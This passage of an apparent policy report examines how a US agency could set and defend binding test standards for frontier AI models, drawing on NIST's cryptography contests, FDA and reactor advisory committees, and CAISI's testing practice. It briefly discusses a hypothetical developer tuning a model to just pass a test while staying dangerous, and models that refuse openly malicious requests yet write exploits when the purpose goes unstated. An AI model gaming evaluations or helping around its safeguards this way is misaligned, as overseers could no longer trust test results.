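| July 2022 | Four algorithms chosen for standards, four more kept for further study |
| August 2023 | Three draft standards, open for comment for 90 days |
| August 2024 | Three final standards |
| March 2025 | One more algorithm, HQC, chosen as an addition |

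SIKE was one of four algorithms that NIST kept for further study in July 2022. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, two researchers in Belgium, published an attack that recovered a key from its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. SIKE had remained in the competition for more than four years. If NIST had stopped after two years and chosen it, the weakness might have become known only after companies had built SIKE into their products.

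Everyone could accept this result because the participants had agreed on what counted as failure. NIST set levels of strength by comparison with existing ciphers. At the lowest level, an attack had to take at least as much computing as finding a key of AES-128, a standard cipher with 2¹²⁸ possible keys. An attack that finishes in an hour on one core takes far less. Other cryptographers could run the program themselves, so they did not have to trust Castryck and Decru or wait for NIST's opinion.

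NIST also got a great deal of expert work without hiring the experts, because academic cryptographers can make a reputation by breaking a famous design and companies wanted to know which algorithm they would have to install. The agency's own group was small. *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2025) has 17 authors. That number is only a rough sign of the staff involved, but it is not far below the 20 to 30 people who may work at CAISSI.

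The program also had a lot of time, taking more than seven and a half years to produce the first three standards. NIST spent two of those years writing and correcting exact specifications for the algorithms it had chosen. HQC was on a similar schedule, with NIST planning a draft for early 2026 and a final standard in 2027, according to SecurityWeek's *NIST Announces HQC as Fifth Standardized Post Quantum Algorithm*.

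### How much of this AI testing has

Only some areas of AI testing have an agreed definition of failure. In cybersecurity, a tester can run a model's attack and see whether it works, although some apparent successes turn out to be crashed servers. In biology, nobody can safely carry out the experiment that would settle the question. One successful attack was enough to eliminate the encryption scheme SIKE, but the number of working attacks a model produces is not enough by itself to determine whether the model is too dangerous to release.

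Outside experts are easier to find, because many researchers look for flaws in AI benchmarks and some would be glad to do the same for a federal one. NIST published every cryptographic candidate in full, but a test of AI models loses much of its value if its questions end up in the next model's training data. An agency could publish the method and a few sample tasks and let a limited group of experts examine the rest, though it would then have perhaps dozens of critics instead of thousands.

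An AI testing standard has to be written in less than seven years, which may be feasible because its mistakes are easier to fix. A mistake in a cryptographic standard is very expensive because replacing encryption in billions of devices can take a decade or more, whereas an agency can replace a flawed set of AI test tasks in weeks if its legal procedure allows it.

### Measuring what the law is about

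CAISI acknowledged on its research blog that many AI evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured," let alone whether the measurement is valid. This scientific weakness is much more serious in a legal limit than in a voluntary guideline, because a company could lose months of sales over a number that does not represent what Congress was worried about.

In Heron's case, the statute forbids "substantial help" to people breaking into computers, but the test counts the attacks Heron writes on its own. A model could fail most of the tasks and still give a mediocre hacker the advice he needs, or it could pass many of them and be useless against a company that watches its network.

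CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recommends that evaluators start with the harm. They would specify the harmful outcome and the threshold, who might cause it, what tools that person already has, which obstacle the model removes, and how much faster or easier the attack becomes. The most direct way to measure the model's effect is a randomized trial in which only some participants get the model. Such trials take months, and by the time they finish, the developer may have replaced the model. People in the control group may also use other AI tools, which are improving, so the comparison changes during the trial.

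DualChem, a chemistry benchmark from October 2026, is a cheaper attempt. The company Scale AI built it under a research agreement signed with the center in February 2025. According to *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026), the government chose chemistry as the subject, and its experts helped define the scope and question categories. Earlier benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests, but DualChem's 600 questions are ambiguous because the same procedure might produce something useful or something dangerous.

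FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models. The models were typically correct about 50 percent of the time, and the best reached roughly 67 percent. Their judgments of how risky a question was differed considerably from experts' judgments. They usually answered even when they had recognized that a question could have a harmful use. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find this pattern.

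A regulator could not simply turn these results into a limit. A binding standard would have to specify whether it limits the questions a model can answer accurately or the ones it will answer for any user. A highly accurate model that refuses reliably may be safer than a less accurate one that answers everything, at least until someone finds a way around the refusals. The 67 percent figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how well a novice with a search engine would do on the same questions.

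### Getting the same answer twice

A developer that fails a test will ask for another run, so the agency needs to know how much a score can vary by chance. NIST AI 800-3, a publication on the statistics of AI evaluation, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its generalized accuracy, which is its expected accuracy on the wider range of questions they represent. ExecutiveGov notes that the two need different calculations. In a simple version of the statistical models that NIST recommends, the probability *p* of a correct answer follows

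log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ability of the model − difficulty of the question

Evaluators estimate both quantities from the results. NIST tried the approach on 22 frontier models and three common benchmarks and found that in many cases it measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

The distinction matters for Heron, whose corrected success rate was 25.25 percent on 800 tasks. Suppose half of the variation in its results comes from differences in task difficulty. A single run then estimates Heron's success on software flaws in general to within about 3.0 percentage points. Ten runs of the same tasks, with the same average, would narrow this only to about 2.2 points, because the agency would still have tested only 800 flaws. If the agency cared only about those 800, ten runs would narrow the margin to about 0.7 points. The limit of 25 percent is within the margin of error in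 all three cases. Because the law is about flaws in general, the agency would learn more from new tasks than from repeating the old ones.

Models with the same average score can also fail in different ways. If one model solves the same 30 percent of tasks every time, and another has a 30 percent chance on each task at every attempt, both average 30 percent. But an attacker who can try each task ten times will succeed on about 97 percent of tasks with the second model (1 − 0.7¹⁰) and still only 30 percent with the first. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) therefore urged the center to evaluate reliability in its own right, alongside accuracy.

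### Defending a pass mark

Scientists can design a good test without deciding what score is acceptable, and they often prefer to. A July best-practice guide from NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government AI testing bodies, does not cover how to interpret results or build new evaluations. NIST's other recent work is not moving toward a common pass mark either. On August 7, NIST opened a draft of its TEVV-Athlon framework for comment. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) explains that the framework has four stages in which an organization designs a custom assessment around its own objectives. A custom assessment suits a hospital choosing software, but a regulator has to treat five competing developers alike, so it needs them all to take the same test.

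To defend a limit, an agency has to connect it to something outside the test. Cryptographers had AES-128 as their reference. For Heron, the agency might measure how often mediocre hackers succeed with tools that are already public, and set the limit some margin above that rate. Alder's lawyers could still dispute the margin, but they would need evidence.

The agency also has to decide whether statistical uncertainty counts for or against the developer. If a test has 800 tasks and a limit of 25 percent, the agency could find a breach only when the whole 95 percent confidence interval is above the limit, which requires a score of at least about 28 percent. Or it could approve a model only when the whole interval is below the limit, which requires a score of about 22 percent or less. For scores in between, such as Heron's 25.25 percent, the result depends on which rule the agency chose. This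 is a policy decision, and it belongs in the published standard so that reviewers do not have to make it under pressure from a developer.

### How quickly tests age

Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very difficult questions from many academic fields. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025), the best model answered 8 percent of the full set correctly. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. That is an average rise of about three percentage points a month over 22 months, though the comparison is not exact because the newer model could use tools.

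Suppose an agency had started work on a rule based on this exam in January 2025, with a limit of 25 percent to identify exceptional models. With the top score rising three points a month, the best model would have reached the limit in about six months. On Public Citizen's average schedule, the final rule would come out in mid-2027, by which time almost any new frontier model would exceed the limit.

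If 25 percent marked a real danger, the rule would work as intended, and all these models would need safeguards. But if the limit was only meant to identify the few most advanced models, it would have stopped working before it took effect. Limits on training computation also become outdated. In its *Response to AISI Chem-Bio AI Model RFI* (2024), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked for regular revisions of the threshold it suggested for chemistry and biology models.

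A model can also score higher because it has already seen the test questions. In July 2026 NIST launched a platform called the AI Technology Evaluation, or AITE, which keeps its test data hidden. Organizations with unpublished data propose a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests in an isolated environment. It publishes each model's scores with a measure of uncertainty. Defense One (2026) reports that the first tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

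NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) started with three tasks and results from one model. NIST's road map (2026) aims for hundreds of tasks but gives no dates, since the pace depends on capacity and on how many organizations take part. *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* warns that scores on so few tasks may not carry over to new ones. None of the three tasks tests whether a model would help an attacker. NIST also takes models in the order they arrive, so one that needs urgent testing could wait behind a routine one. The platform is still useful practice for a regulator, which would need the same secure storage, automated scoring and rules for handling other people's data.

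Hidden questions solve only part of the problem, because models also get better at questions they have never seen. Replacing a test is slow; DualChem took 20 months from the research agreement to publication.

### Fixed limits or broad duties

With a fixed limit in a binding rule, Alder knows in advance what Heron must not do, every developer faces the same number, and a small agency can check compliance without debating what safety means each time. But Alder can train Heron to score 24 percent on tasks of the expected type while leaving it dangerous in other ways. Keeping the tasks secret helps, as long as the procedure is public. NIST does this in its face recognition tests, where companies know the rules and the scoring but don't see the test images.

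Updating the limit is harder because an agency that cites a voluntary standard in a regulation adopts one particular edition. If the standards body publishes a better version, the old one remains the law until the agency changes its rule. NIST could therefore improve its testing guideline every six months while developers remained legally bound to a three-year-old version.

Congress could instead impose a broad duty, such as taking reasonable precautions against helping attackers, and leave the details to guidance. In 2015 the Supreme Court confirmed that agencies may change their interpretations of existing rules without notice and comment, so an agency could issue new guidance within weeks of a new kind of attack. But it cannot punish a company just for ignoring guidance. It has to prove that the company broke the underlying duty, which requires experts who can explain in each case why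 the company's precautions were unreasonable. A broad duty therefore shifts staff work from writing rules to enforcing them.

A secretary who can use guidance to tighten a test in a week can loosen it just as quickly, perhaps because a developer complained to the White House. Rulemaking is slower, which protects the public from such weakening and companies from sudden demands.

A combination of a binding rule and guidance would probably work best for frontier models. The rule would specify which harms count, what evidence a developer must produce, how the agency treats uncertainty and how often it must review its limits. The guidance would contain the test tasks and the current numerical limits. Congress could add a safe harbor, under which a developer that meets the current guidance counts as complying with the rule unless the agency shows otherwise. Most developers would then follow the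 guidance without being ordered to, and the agency could save its experts for disputed cases.

The rule could also set a relative limit, for instance on how much a model adds to what attackers can already do with public tools. Such a limit would not need a new number every year. A serious weakness is that if each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, each one passes, and after ten releases attackers can do things that nobody would have approved in one step. For the worst outcomes, such as help with a biological weapon, the rule would still need an absolute limit that does not rise as public tools improve.

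## What an expert advisory committee can and cannot do

To set sensible limits for frontier models, an agency needs experts in subjects from enzymes to power grids, but CAISI has only 20 to 30 employees. Agencies often fill gaps in expertise with an advisory committee, a group of outside experts who meet a few times a year and make recommendations. A committee can find mistakes in a draft standard for very little money, but it cannot run tests or overrule the agency. The Trump administration has closed or sidelined many advisory committees since January 2025.

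### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA) covers most advisory groups that the president or an agency sets up or controls and that have at least one member from outside the federal government. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, a guide for Congress, count 1,021 committees in fiscal 2023. Statutes required 58 percent of them. Agencies created most of the others on their own initiative or with permission.

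A committee needs a charter that sets out its mission, its duties and roughly how often it will meet. It cannot do anything until the agency has filed the charter, and the agency must file again every two years. The head of the agency normally chooses the members, who must be "fairly balanced" in their points of view. A federal official calls each meeting, approves the agenda and has to be in the room, so an agency that doesn't want advice can choose not to call a meeting.

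Meetings are normally open to the public. The agency announces them at least 15 days ahead, keeps detailed minutes and accepts written statements from anyone. It may close all or part of a meeting for any of ten reasons, such as to protect trade secrets or classified information. Members can also prepare for a meeting in private, and the act does not cover subcommittees that report only to the main committee.

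Most outside members are either special government employees or representatives. Special government employees work for the government for up to 130 days a year, give their own best judgment and disclose their finances. Representatives speak for a group such as an industry or a labor union. Agencies don't check representatives for conflicts of interest, because they are expected to take a side.

A special government employee may not take part in a matter that could affect their own finances or those of a spouse or child, unless the agency grants a waiver. According to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), the agency may grant one only if the financial interest is too small to affect the member's work or the agency's need for the member outweighs the potential conflict.

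The agency may reject the advice. If the president set up the committee, the president must tell Congress what the government will do about the committee's public recommendations, or why it will do nothing. FACA does not require a response to any other committee's recommendations.

### Reactor safety

In 1956 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned the Atomic Energy Commission that there was not enough information to be sure a planned reactor near Detroit would be safe for the public. The commission allowed construction anyway and withheld the committee's report. In response, Congress wrote the committee into law in 1957 and required it to report publicly on license applications for power reactors. Some of the Detroit reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

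The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards now advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, its duties cover both the hazards of particular reactors and "the adequacy of proposed safety standards." An equivalent committee for AI would review both Heron and the test standard. The NRC can still license a reactor that the committee objects to, but opponents and judges can read the committee's report in the application's public record.

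On May 23, 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to the statutory minimum. The White House's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* also requires the committee's reviews of permits and licenses to focus on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy." The order gave the NRC nine months to begin a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and 18 months to finish, according to Winston & Strawn's *Reforming the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The committee therefore lost capacity just as the NRC was about to produce an unusual number of new safety rules. The order required a team of at least 20 officials, about the size of CAISI, to draft those rules.

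The president could not abolish the committee, because only Congress can repeal its statute, but he could cut everything the statute did not clearly require. If Congress wants a committee to review every standard for frontier models, it has to write that duty into the law rather than rely on a general power to advise.

### Votes at the Food and Drug Administration

The FDA has about 30 advisory committees. They often vote on a specific question, such as whether the agency should approve a new drug, so it is possible to count how often the FDA follows their advice.

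*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, Milbank Quarterly, 2019) examined 376 meetings with votes from 2008 through 2015. The FDA's final action departed from the committee's advice in 22 percent of cases, and in three-quarters of those the FDA was stricter. Departures were more common when committee members were divided and when the question concerned the safety of a product already on the market. Media coverage, public statements at the meetings and members' conflicts of interest made no measurable difference to how often the FDA and the committee disagreed.

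The committees met 759 times in those eight years and voted at only 404 of the meetings, according to *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019).

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers drug committees from 2010 through 2021. The FDA's actions matched 262 of 298 votes, or 88 percent. When they differed, the FDA had mostly approved drugs the committees had voted against, which seems to contradict the earlier finding.

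The timing of the FDA's decisions explains most of the contradiction. One year after the votes on new drugs, the FDA had not approved 22 of the 149 drugs with a positive vote and had approved 8 of the 66 with a negative vote. It was stricter than the committee in 73 percent of these 30 disagreements, almost the same share as in the Milbank study, which also followed decisions for one year. By November 2022, the FDA had approved most of the 22 and another dozen of the drugs that committees had rejected, often after new evidence came in. It rarely asked the committees to review that evidence.

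| Period | What the study counted | How often the FDA departed from the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2015 | 376 meetings on all medical products | 22% |
| 2010–2021 | 298 votes on drugs | 12% |
| 2020–2024 | Drug committee votes, counted by the investment bank Jefferies | 16% |
| 2025 | 7 drug committee votes, same source | 43% |

The figures for the last two periods come from BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Seven votes are too few to establish a trend. If the FDA still disagreed 16 percent of the time on average, then by chance it would go against three or more of seven votes in about one year out of eleven.

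These numbers do not show that the committees changed the FDA's decisions. Daval and colleagues point out that the members may have predicted what the FDA would decide, or the FDA may have organized the committees to get the answer it wanted.

### How the FDA came to use its committees less

The FDA was already consulting its committees less before 2025. It sent 55 percent of the drugs it approved in 2010 to a committee but only 6 percent in 2021, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*. Committee meetings across all subjects then fell from 38 in 2024 to 14 in 2025, according to *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*, a STAT article republished by the National Center for Health Research.

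George Tidmarsh, then the FDA's head of drug regulation, said in September 2025 that he would like to "abandon" advisory committee meetings on individual drugs. He thought they were redundant and too much work for the company and the agency. He has a point about the work, since FDA reviewers have usually spent months on an application before a committee spends a day on it. But when the FDA rejects a drug, it publishes its letter after the decision. Lurie, a consumer advocate, told KFF Health News that a committee meeting lets outsiders comment before the agency decides (*Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*).

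The FDA has partly replaced its advisory committees with hand-picked "expert panels." Critics said two panels in the summer of 2025, one on antidepressants in pregnancy and one on hormone therapy, were one-sided. Daval and Kesselheim, two of the researchers who had counted the drug votes, argued that such panels may violate the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) (Craven, 2026, *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements*). FDA officials told the GAO that the act doesn't apply to the panels.

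An agency can tilt even a formal committee by choosing its members. In July 2026 the FDA convened one on peptides, a group of unapproved drugs popular with followers of Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Perrone (2026), in *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*, reported before the meeting that the members would include people who promote the drugs. According to Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, the committee narrowly backed wider use of four peptides despite a lack of substantive evidence that they are safe or work. A future Commerce Secretary could fill an AI committee with people who think frontier models are harmless, or with people who want to ban them, and then cite its advice as independent.

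### The radiation standards committee

The closest match to a committee for AI testing standards is the FDA's obscure Technical Electronic Product Radiation Safety Standards Committee, which Congress created in 1968. The agency must consult it before setting mandatory limits on radiation from electronic products, including microwave ovens, lasers, CT scanners and sunlamps. FDA's *Technical Electronic Product Radiation Safety Standards Committee* lists 15 seats, five each for industry, government and the general public. One of the public seats belongs to organized labor. Every member must have technical training and experience in a relevant field.

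The FDA's procedure for consulting its radiation safety committee would suit AI well. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Establishment of the Technical Electronic Product Radiation Safety Standards Committee (TEPRSSC)*, the FDA must send the committee a draft standard before publishing the proposal, while the text is still easy to change. The committee ordinarily reports within 60 days of considering the draft and can take another 30. It may also propose its own standards, but the FDA makes the final decision.

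An advisory committee is also cheap. FDA's *Charter Technical Electronic Products Radiations Safety Standards Committee* estimates $29,333 a year for members' pay and travel and $100,937 for half a staff position to support them. The total of about $130,000 is less than a third of what one employee would cost at an equipped CAISSI.

But the committee is barely functioning. In March 2026, FDA's *Roster of the Technical Electronic Product Radiation Safety Standards Committee* listed 11 vacancies, no chair and four members, none from industry and all with expired terms. A quorum requires ten members, with at least three from each group, so those four could not have held a valid meeting. Some appointments may have been under way. The committee's charter expires on December 24, 2026, unless the FDA renews it.

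The FDA's standards have moved slowly too. In December 2015 the agency proposed amendments to its standard for sunlamps, and FDA's *October 25-26, 2016 Technical Electronic Product Radiation Safety Standards Committee Meeting* (2016) lists an update on them in the committee's agenda. In March 2026, more than ten years after the proposal, a Federal Register notice (2026) still described the amendments as proposed. The committee may have had little to do with the delay. But an agency that writes few standards has little reason to fill the committee's seats, and the vacancies make it harder to write new standards.

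When a law requires an agency to consult an advisory committee before acting, officials can block a standard they dislike by leaving the committee's seats vacant. Letting the agency act without the committee would prevent this, but officials who dislike advice could then avoid it by not appointing members. Congress could reduce both risks by letting an outside scientific body, such as the National Academies, fill any seat on an AI committee that stays empty for more than 90 days.

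### Committees that already advise on AI

The National AI Advisory Committee has the broadest mandate. Congress created it in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and it must report to the president and Congress at least every three years. Its record on the government's AI site, *National AI Advisory Committee*, lists 22 meetings held by September 2024. Its papers, listed in NIST's *NAIAC Document Archive* (2025), cover topics from procurement to international policy. One paper from October 2023 recommends institutions to support safer AI systems.

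On January 28, 2025, eight days after Trump took office, the National AI Advisory Committee voted for a draft report with ten priorities for his administration, according to Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025). FedScoop notes that Trump had signed the law that created the committee. By July 2025, NIST's page *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* listed no upcoming meetings. The committee still exists in law, but even a committee created by Congress cannot do business without an approved charter.

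Congress may reauthorize the 2020 law. A January hearing was meant to help members do so, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). Members could use the reauthorization to give the advisory committee a narrower and more useful task, such as reviewing each draft testing standard. Its present mandate covers all of AI policy, which leaves little time to examine the scoring rules of one test.

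NIST has its own advisory committee, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. Congress created it in 1988, and most of its members come from industry. It reviews NIST's policies, organization, budget and programs as a whole. It could warn that CAISSI has too few biologists, but it is not set up to say whether Heron's limit should be 25 percent.

The consortium that NIST founded in 2024 to support the AI Safety Institute is closer to the technical work. More than 200 companies, universities and nonprofits joined and signed research agreements with NIST. FACA does not apply to groups whose members exchange information or advise individually, so NIST can consult the consortium's members quickly and in private. To stay exempt, the consortium shouldn't vote on a standard or issue a common recommendation. The agency hears many opinions and can choose among them, and the public may never learn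 which ones it rejected.

The Cyber Safety Review Board investigated major security failures, much as accident investigators do after a plane crash. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and its members came from government and the security industry. The Department of Homeland Security exempted it from the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) so that it could handle sensitive evidence. In April 2024 the board published a report concluding that Microsoft could have prevented Chinese hackers from breaking into its email service. In January 2025 the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board, which no statute protected. The board was in the middle of investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies, and no one was required to finish that investigation.

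The dismissals went far beyond cybersecurity. The administration had terminated or suspended more than 100 advisory committees by July 2026, according to NPR's *Trump cuts target federal advisory boards* (2026). Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026) reports that a patient on a long COVID committee learned by email after a few months that it no longer existed. A procurement committee lost its group on the responsible use of AI in government, which had begun work shortly before the 2024 election, according to The Fulcrum. But the White House's *Continuance of Certain Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) extended several committees until September 30, 2027, including one on telecommunications security.

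| Committee | What it reviews | Legal basis | Recent position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safeguards | License applications and safety standards | Statute | Cut to its legal minimum in 2025 |
| FDA drug committees | Individual drugs and general questions | Varies; the FDA usually decides whether to consult them | Far fewer meetings in 2025 |
| Radiation standards | Draft limits for electronic products | Statute; the FDA must consult it | Four listed members in March 2026, too few to meet |
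| National AI Advisory Committee | AI policy in general | Statute | No meetings scheduled in July 2025 |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Major security failures | Executive order | Members dismissed in January 2025 |

### Experts with ties to developers

Much of the knowledge about frontier models is inside the companies that build them. People who have left those companies may still own shares, and many university researchers depend on developers for grants, computing power or early access to models. An AI advisory committee would therefore face conflicts of interest much more often than most FDA committees do.

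The GAO looked at 17 FDA meetings on painkillers and related drugs between June 2018 and May 2025. The FDA sent 496 invitations to committee members, and there were 15 recusals, or 3 percent of the invitations. The agency granted one waiver, to a member who owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing companies, less than 5 percent of that person's investments outside real estate. It also let members take part seven times although someone might have questioned their impartiality.

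A former Alder engineer could easily have most of her savings in Alder shares, and the FDA's reasoning in that case would not cover her. The agency would have to argue that its need for her expertise outweighed the risk from her conflict of interest. Waivers can become routine in a specialized field, as they did on the cancer drug committee, which had 24 in about six years, more than any other drug committee.

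The FDA's procedures are a flawed model. In 2019 the agency withdrew its guidance on judging committee members' financial conflicts, and by March 2026 it had not replaced it, more than 13 years after Congress required new guidance. As a result, the public cannot tell whether the agency treats members with similar conflicts alike. An AI committee would need published conflict rules from the start, because its members could have stakes in any of about five rival developers.

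Reserving seats for the public does not by itself prevent conflicts of interest. Patient and consumer representatives on FDA committees often have ties to groups that drug companies fund, according to a study described in Millman's *Patient and Consumer Reps on FDA Advisory Committees Frequently Tied to Pharma-Funded* (2026). At some meetings, more than half of them had such ties, RAPS's *Study* reports. A representative from a safety nonprofit whose donors made their money at an AI company would raise a similar question about independence.

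An agency that excluded everyone with a tie would lose many of the people who know how developers train and test their models. It makes more sense to let people with ties inform the committee but not vote. The FDA invites guest speakers who have conflicts, without a formal waiver, as long as they acknowledge their interests. Alder's engineers could explain to an AI committee why a test overstates Heron's abilities and then leave the decision to others. The radiation committee's rules are less suitable because they require three of the five industry members for a quorum. Under the same rules, three developers could block an AI committee's meeting by not attending.

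Conflicts of interest are also easier to manage for a general standard than for a single model. Federal ethics rules let a special government employee work on a general rule that affects their private employer only as one of a class, but this exemption does not cover shares the employee owns. With five developers, the class is small, and a limit could affect one of them much more than the rest.

### Secret evidence

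A committee cannot judge a test properly without seeing the tasks, which the agency has to keep secret. Some evidence would also be classified, including the NSA's threshold for covered models, and some would belong to the developer.

FACA allows closed sessions for such material. The agency could discuss the method in public, show the tasks to members in private and then publish the vote and the reasons for it. A subcommittee of members with security clearances could examine the classified parts and report to the others. The law on reactor safeguards has similarly made reports public, except for classified details, since 1957.

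Members would still need clearances, which can take many months and would exclude most foreign experts. If the subcommittee did most of the work, the public would have to trust a handful of people the agency had chosen. That is better than trusting the NSA's director alone, but it does not provide the independent check that thousands of cryptographers gave NIST on its encryption standards.

### Meetings and deadlines

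The June order gives the government up to 30 days with a covered model before trusted partners receive it. Suppose CAISSI gets access to Heron on January 30 and has its first results on February 10. Committee meetings require 15 days' notice, so if CAISSI announces one that day, the members can meet on February 25 at the earliest, four days before the window closes. They would have to read the results, deliberate and agree on advice in those four days, which would leave the agency almost no time to use it.

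The president can shorten the notice period for national security or in exceptional circumstances, after publishing the reason. It would be more practical to schedule a monthly meeting and cancel it if no model needs attention. That might work for a dispute over a borderline result such as Heron's, though the experts would have to keep a day free every month.

A committee is much better suited to writing standards. Even if it took the radiation committee's full 90 days, it would add little to a rulemaking that normally takes two to four years, and it could save time if it caught a mistake that would otherwise end up in court. The same members could review the numerical limits in guidance once or twice a year. They should not have to approve every urgent change, because a new method of cheating can make a test useless within days.

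### An agency that has to answer

A committee's influence depends a good deal on how the agency responds to its advice. If a committee reported that Heron's limit was too high, the Commerce Department could, under FACA, file the report and keep the limit.

The Clean Air Act shows how Congress can change this without letting the committee decide. When the Environmental Protection Agency proposes an air quality standard that differs in an important respect from its scientific advisers' recommendations, it must explain why. In 2006 the agency kept its annual limit for fine particles at 15 micrograms per cubic meter, although most of the advisers had recommended 13 or 14. A federal appeals court, which could compare the limit with the advisers' recommendation, sent it back in 2009 because the agency had not adequately explained why 15 micrograms was enough to protect public health.

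A law on frontier models could require the agency to publish a written answer to each recommendation within 60 days and before the standard becomes final. If the committee warned that crashed servers would count as successes, the agency would have to fix the scoring rule or explain why it had not. Each answer would take some staff time. The requirement could also help developers weaken a standard, because Alder's lawyers could cite the committee whenever the agency had ignored advice in the company's favor.

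Under FACA, a bill that creates an advisory committee should also give it a clear purpose, balanced membership and protection for its independent judgment, and should cover its funding, staff, reporting dates and duration. For an AI committee, Congress would do well to add a minimum number of meetings, because otherwise the official who calls them can choose to call none.

### Whether a committee can replace staff

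A committee can bring in people the government could not hire full-time. A biologist or security engineer who would not give up a private salary for a federal one might spend ten days a year on an important standard. Under the 130-day limit, 15 members could in theory contribute 1,950 days a year, about as much as nine full-time employees, which would increase CAISI's workforce by at least 30 percent.

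Most members have other jobs. If all 15 gave ten days a year, they would contribute 150 days, about two-thirds of one employee's working year. Going by the radiation committee's charter, supporting them would take half of one employee's time, so CAISSI would gain almost no working time. The benefit would be access to 15 specialties, including some that it needs for only a few days a year. For example, a virologist who spots a useless question in a draft test can save the staff weeks of work.

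Committees are least useful when an agency is short of staff. Before a May 2025 meeting on cancer drugs, a hiring freeze kept the FDA from recruiting temporary members with the right expertise, which contributed to what an insider described to BioSpace as "absolute chaos" at the meeting. Staff also have to prepare the evidence and write questions that the members can answer. If a developer prepares the evidence because the agency has nobody to do it, the committee will mostly be reviewing the developer's argument.

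No committee can run 800 tasks, read the logs or spend three days explaining the results to a judge. In Heron's case, the outside experts warned about server crashes in time, but nobody at the agency was free to write a rule for counting the crashes.

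## How a government test of a frontier model is run

In the summer of 2026, CAISI took 22 days to evaluate GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16 and that anyone could download. Closed American models take more preparation because the center has to agree with the developer on what its staff may see. It also has to finish before a release date that the developer chooses. Computers run most of the tests, while staff find the settings that bring out a model's full ability and check what the model did. With 20 to 30 employees, the center can probably evaluate one or two models thoroughly at a time.

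### The agreement and the form of access

Testing a closed model starts with a contract. In May 2026, the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements cover testing before and after release, including in classified environments. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that the center convenes. By the time of the announcement, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

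Alder's agreement would have to specify which version of Heron the government tests, how many queries it may run, whether its staff may read the model's reasoning and who may publish the results. A first contract could easily take lawyers and the Partnerships team weeks. If Alder keeps training Heron after the test, the results will describe a model that no customer will use, so the center would need a right to be told about later changes and to repeat part of the test.

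Testers usually send questions to a closed model through an API, the kind of connection customers' software uses. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the center tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models this way, but downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers. The center can repeat a test on its own copy as often as it likes, and the developer never sees the questions. Alder could record all 800 of Heron's tasks if they were sent through an API, and train its next model on them, unless the contract forbids it.

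Classified questions cannot go through an ordinary API, so the model has to run on a secure network, and everyone who reads its answers needs a clearance. Since a clearance can take many months, the agency needs cleared staff before it receives the model.

Testers also want a version with fewer safeguards, to see what the model could do for someone who got around them. Some safeguards are filters that developers put around a model, while others come from training the model to refuse. For its published comparison with GLM-5.2, the center tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 without the filters but with the refusal training still in place. Refusing a task lowers a model's score, so the scores may understate what someone who stole a model and altered it could do. NIST says that developers frequently give the center models with reduced or removed safeguards, which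 may include versions that the public comparisons leave out.

### Choosing the tests

A model's ability to write an attack and its willingness to write one for a stranger need separate tests. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 requests that openly stated a malicious purpose. When the center gave it ten exploit-writing tasks that did not state one, it never refused. An evaluator who used only the 30 requests would have thought the safeguards were fairly good.

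Public benchmarks are quick to run and easy to compare, but a developer may have trained on the questions. The center therefore built PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding. On a public benchmark of software problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1. The gap was wider on PortBench, where GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7. This result justifies keeping a private test, though it does not prove that GLM-5.2 had seen the public questions, because the two benchmarks measure different skills.

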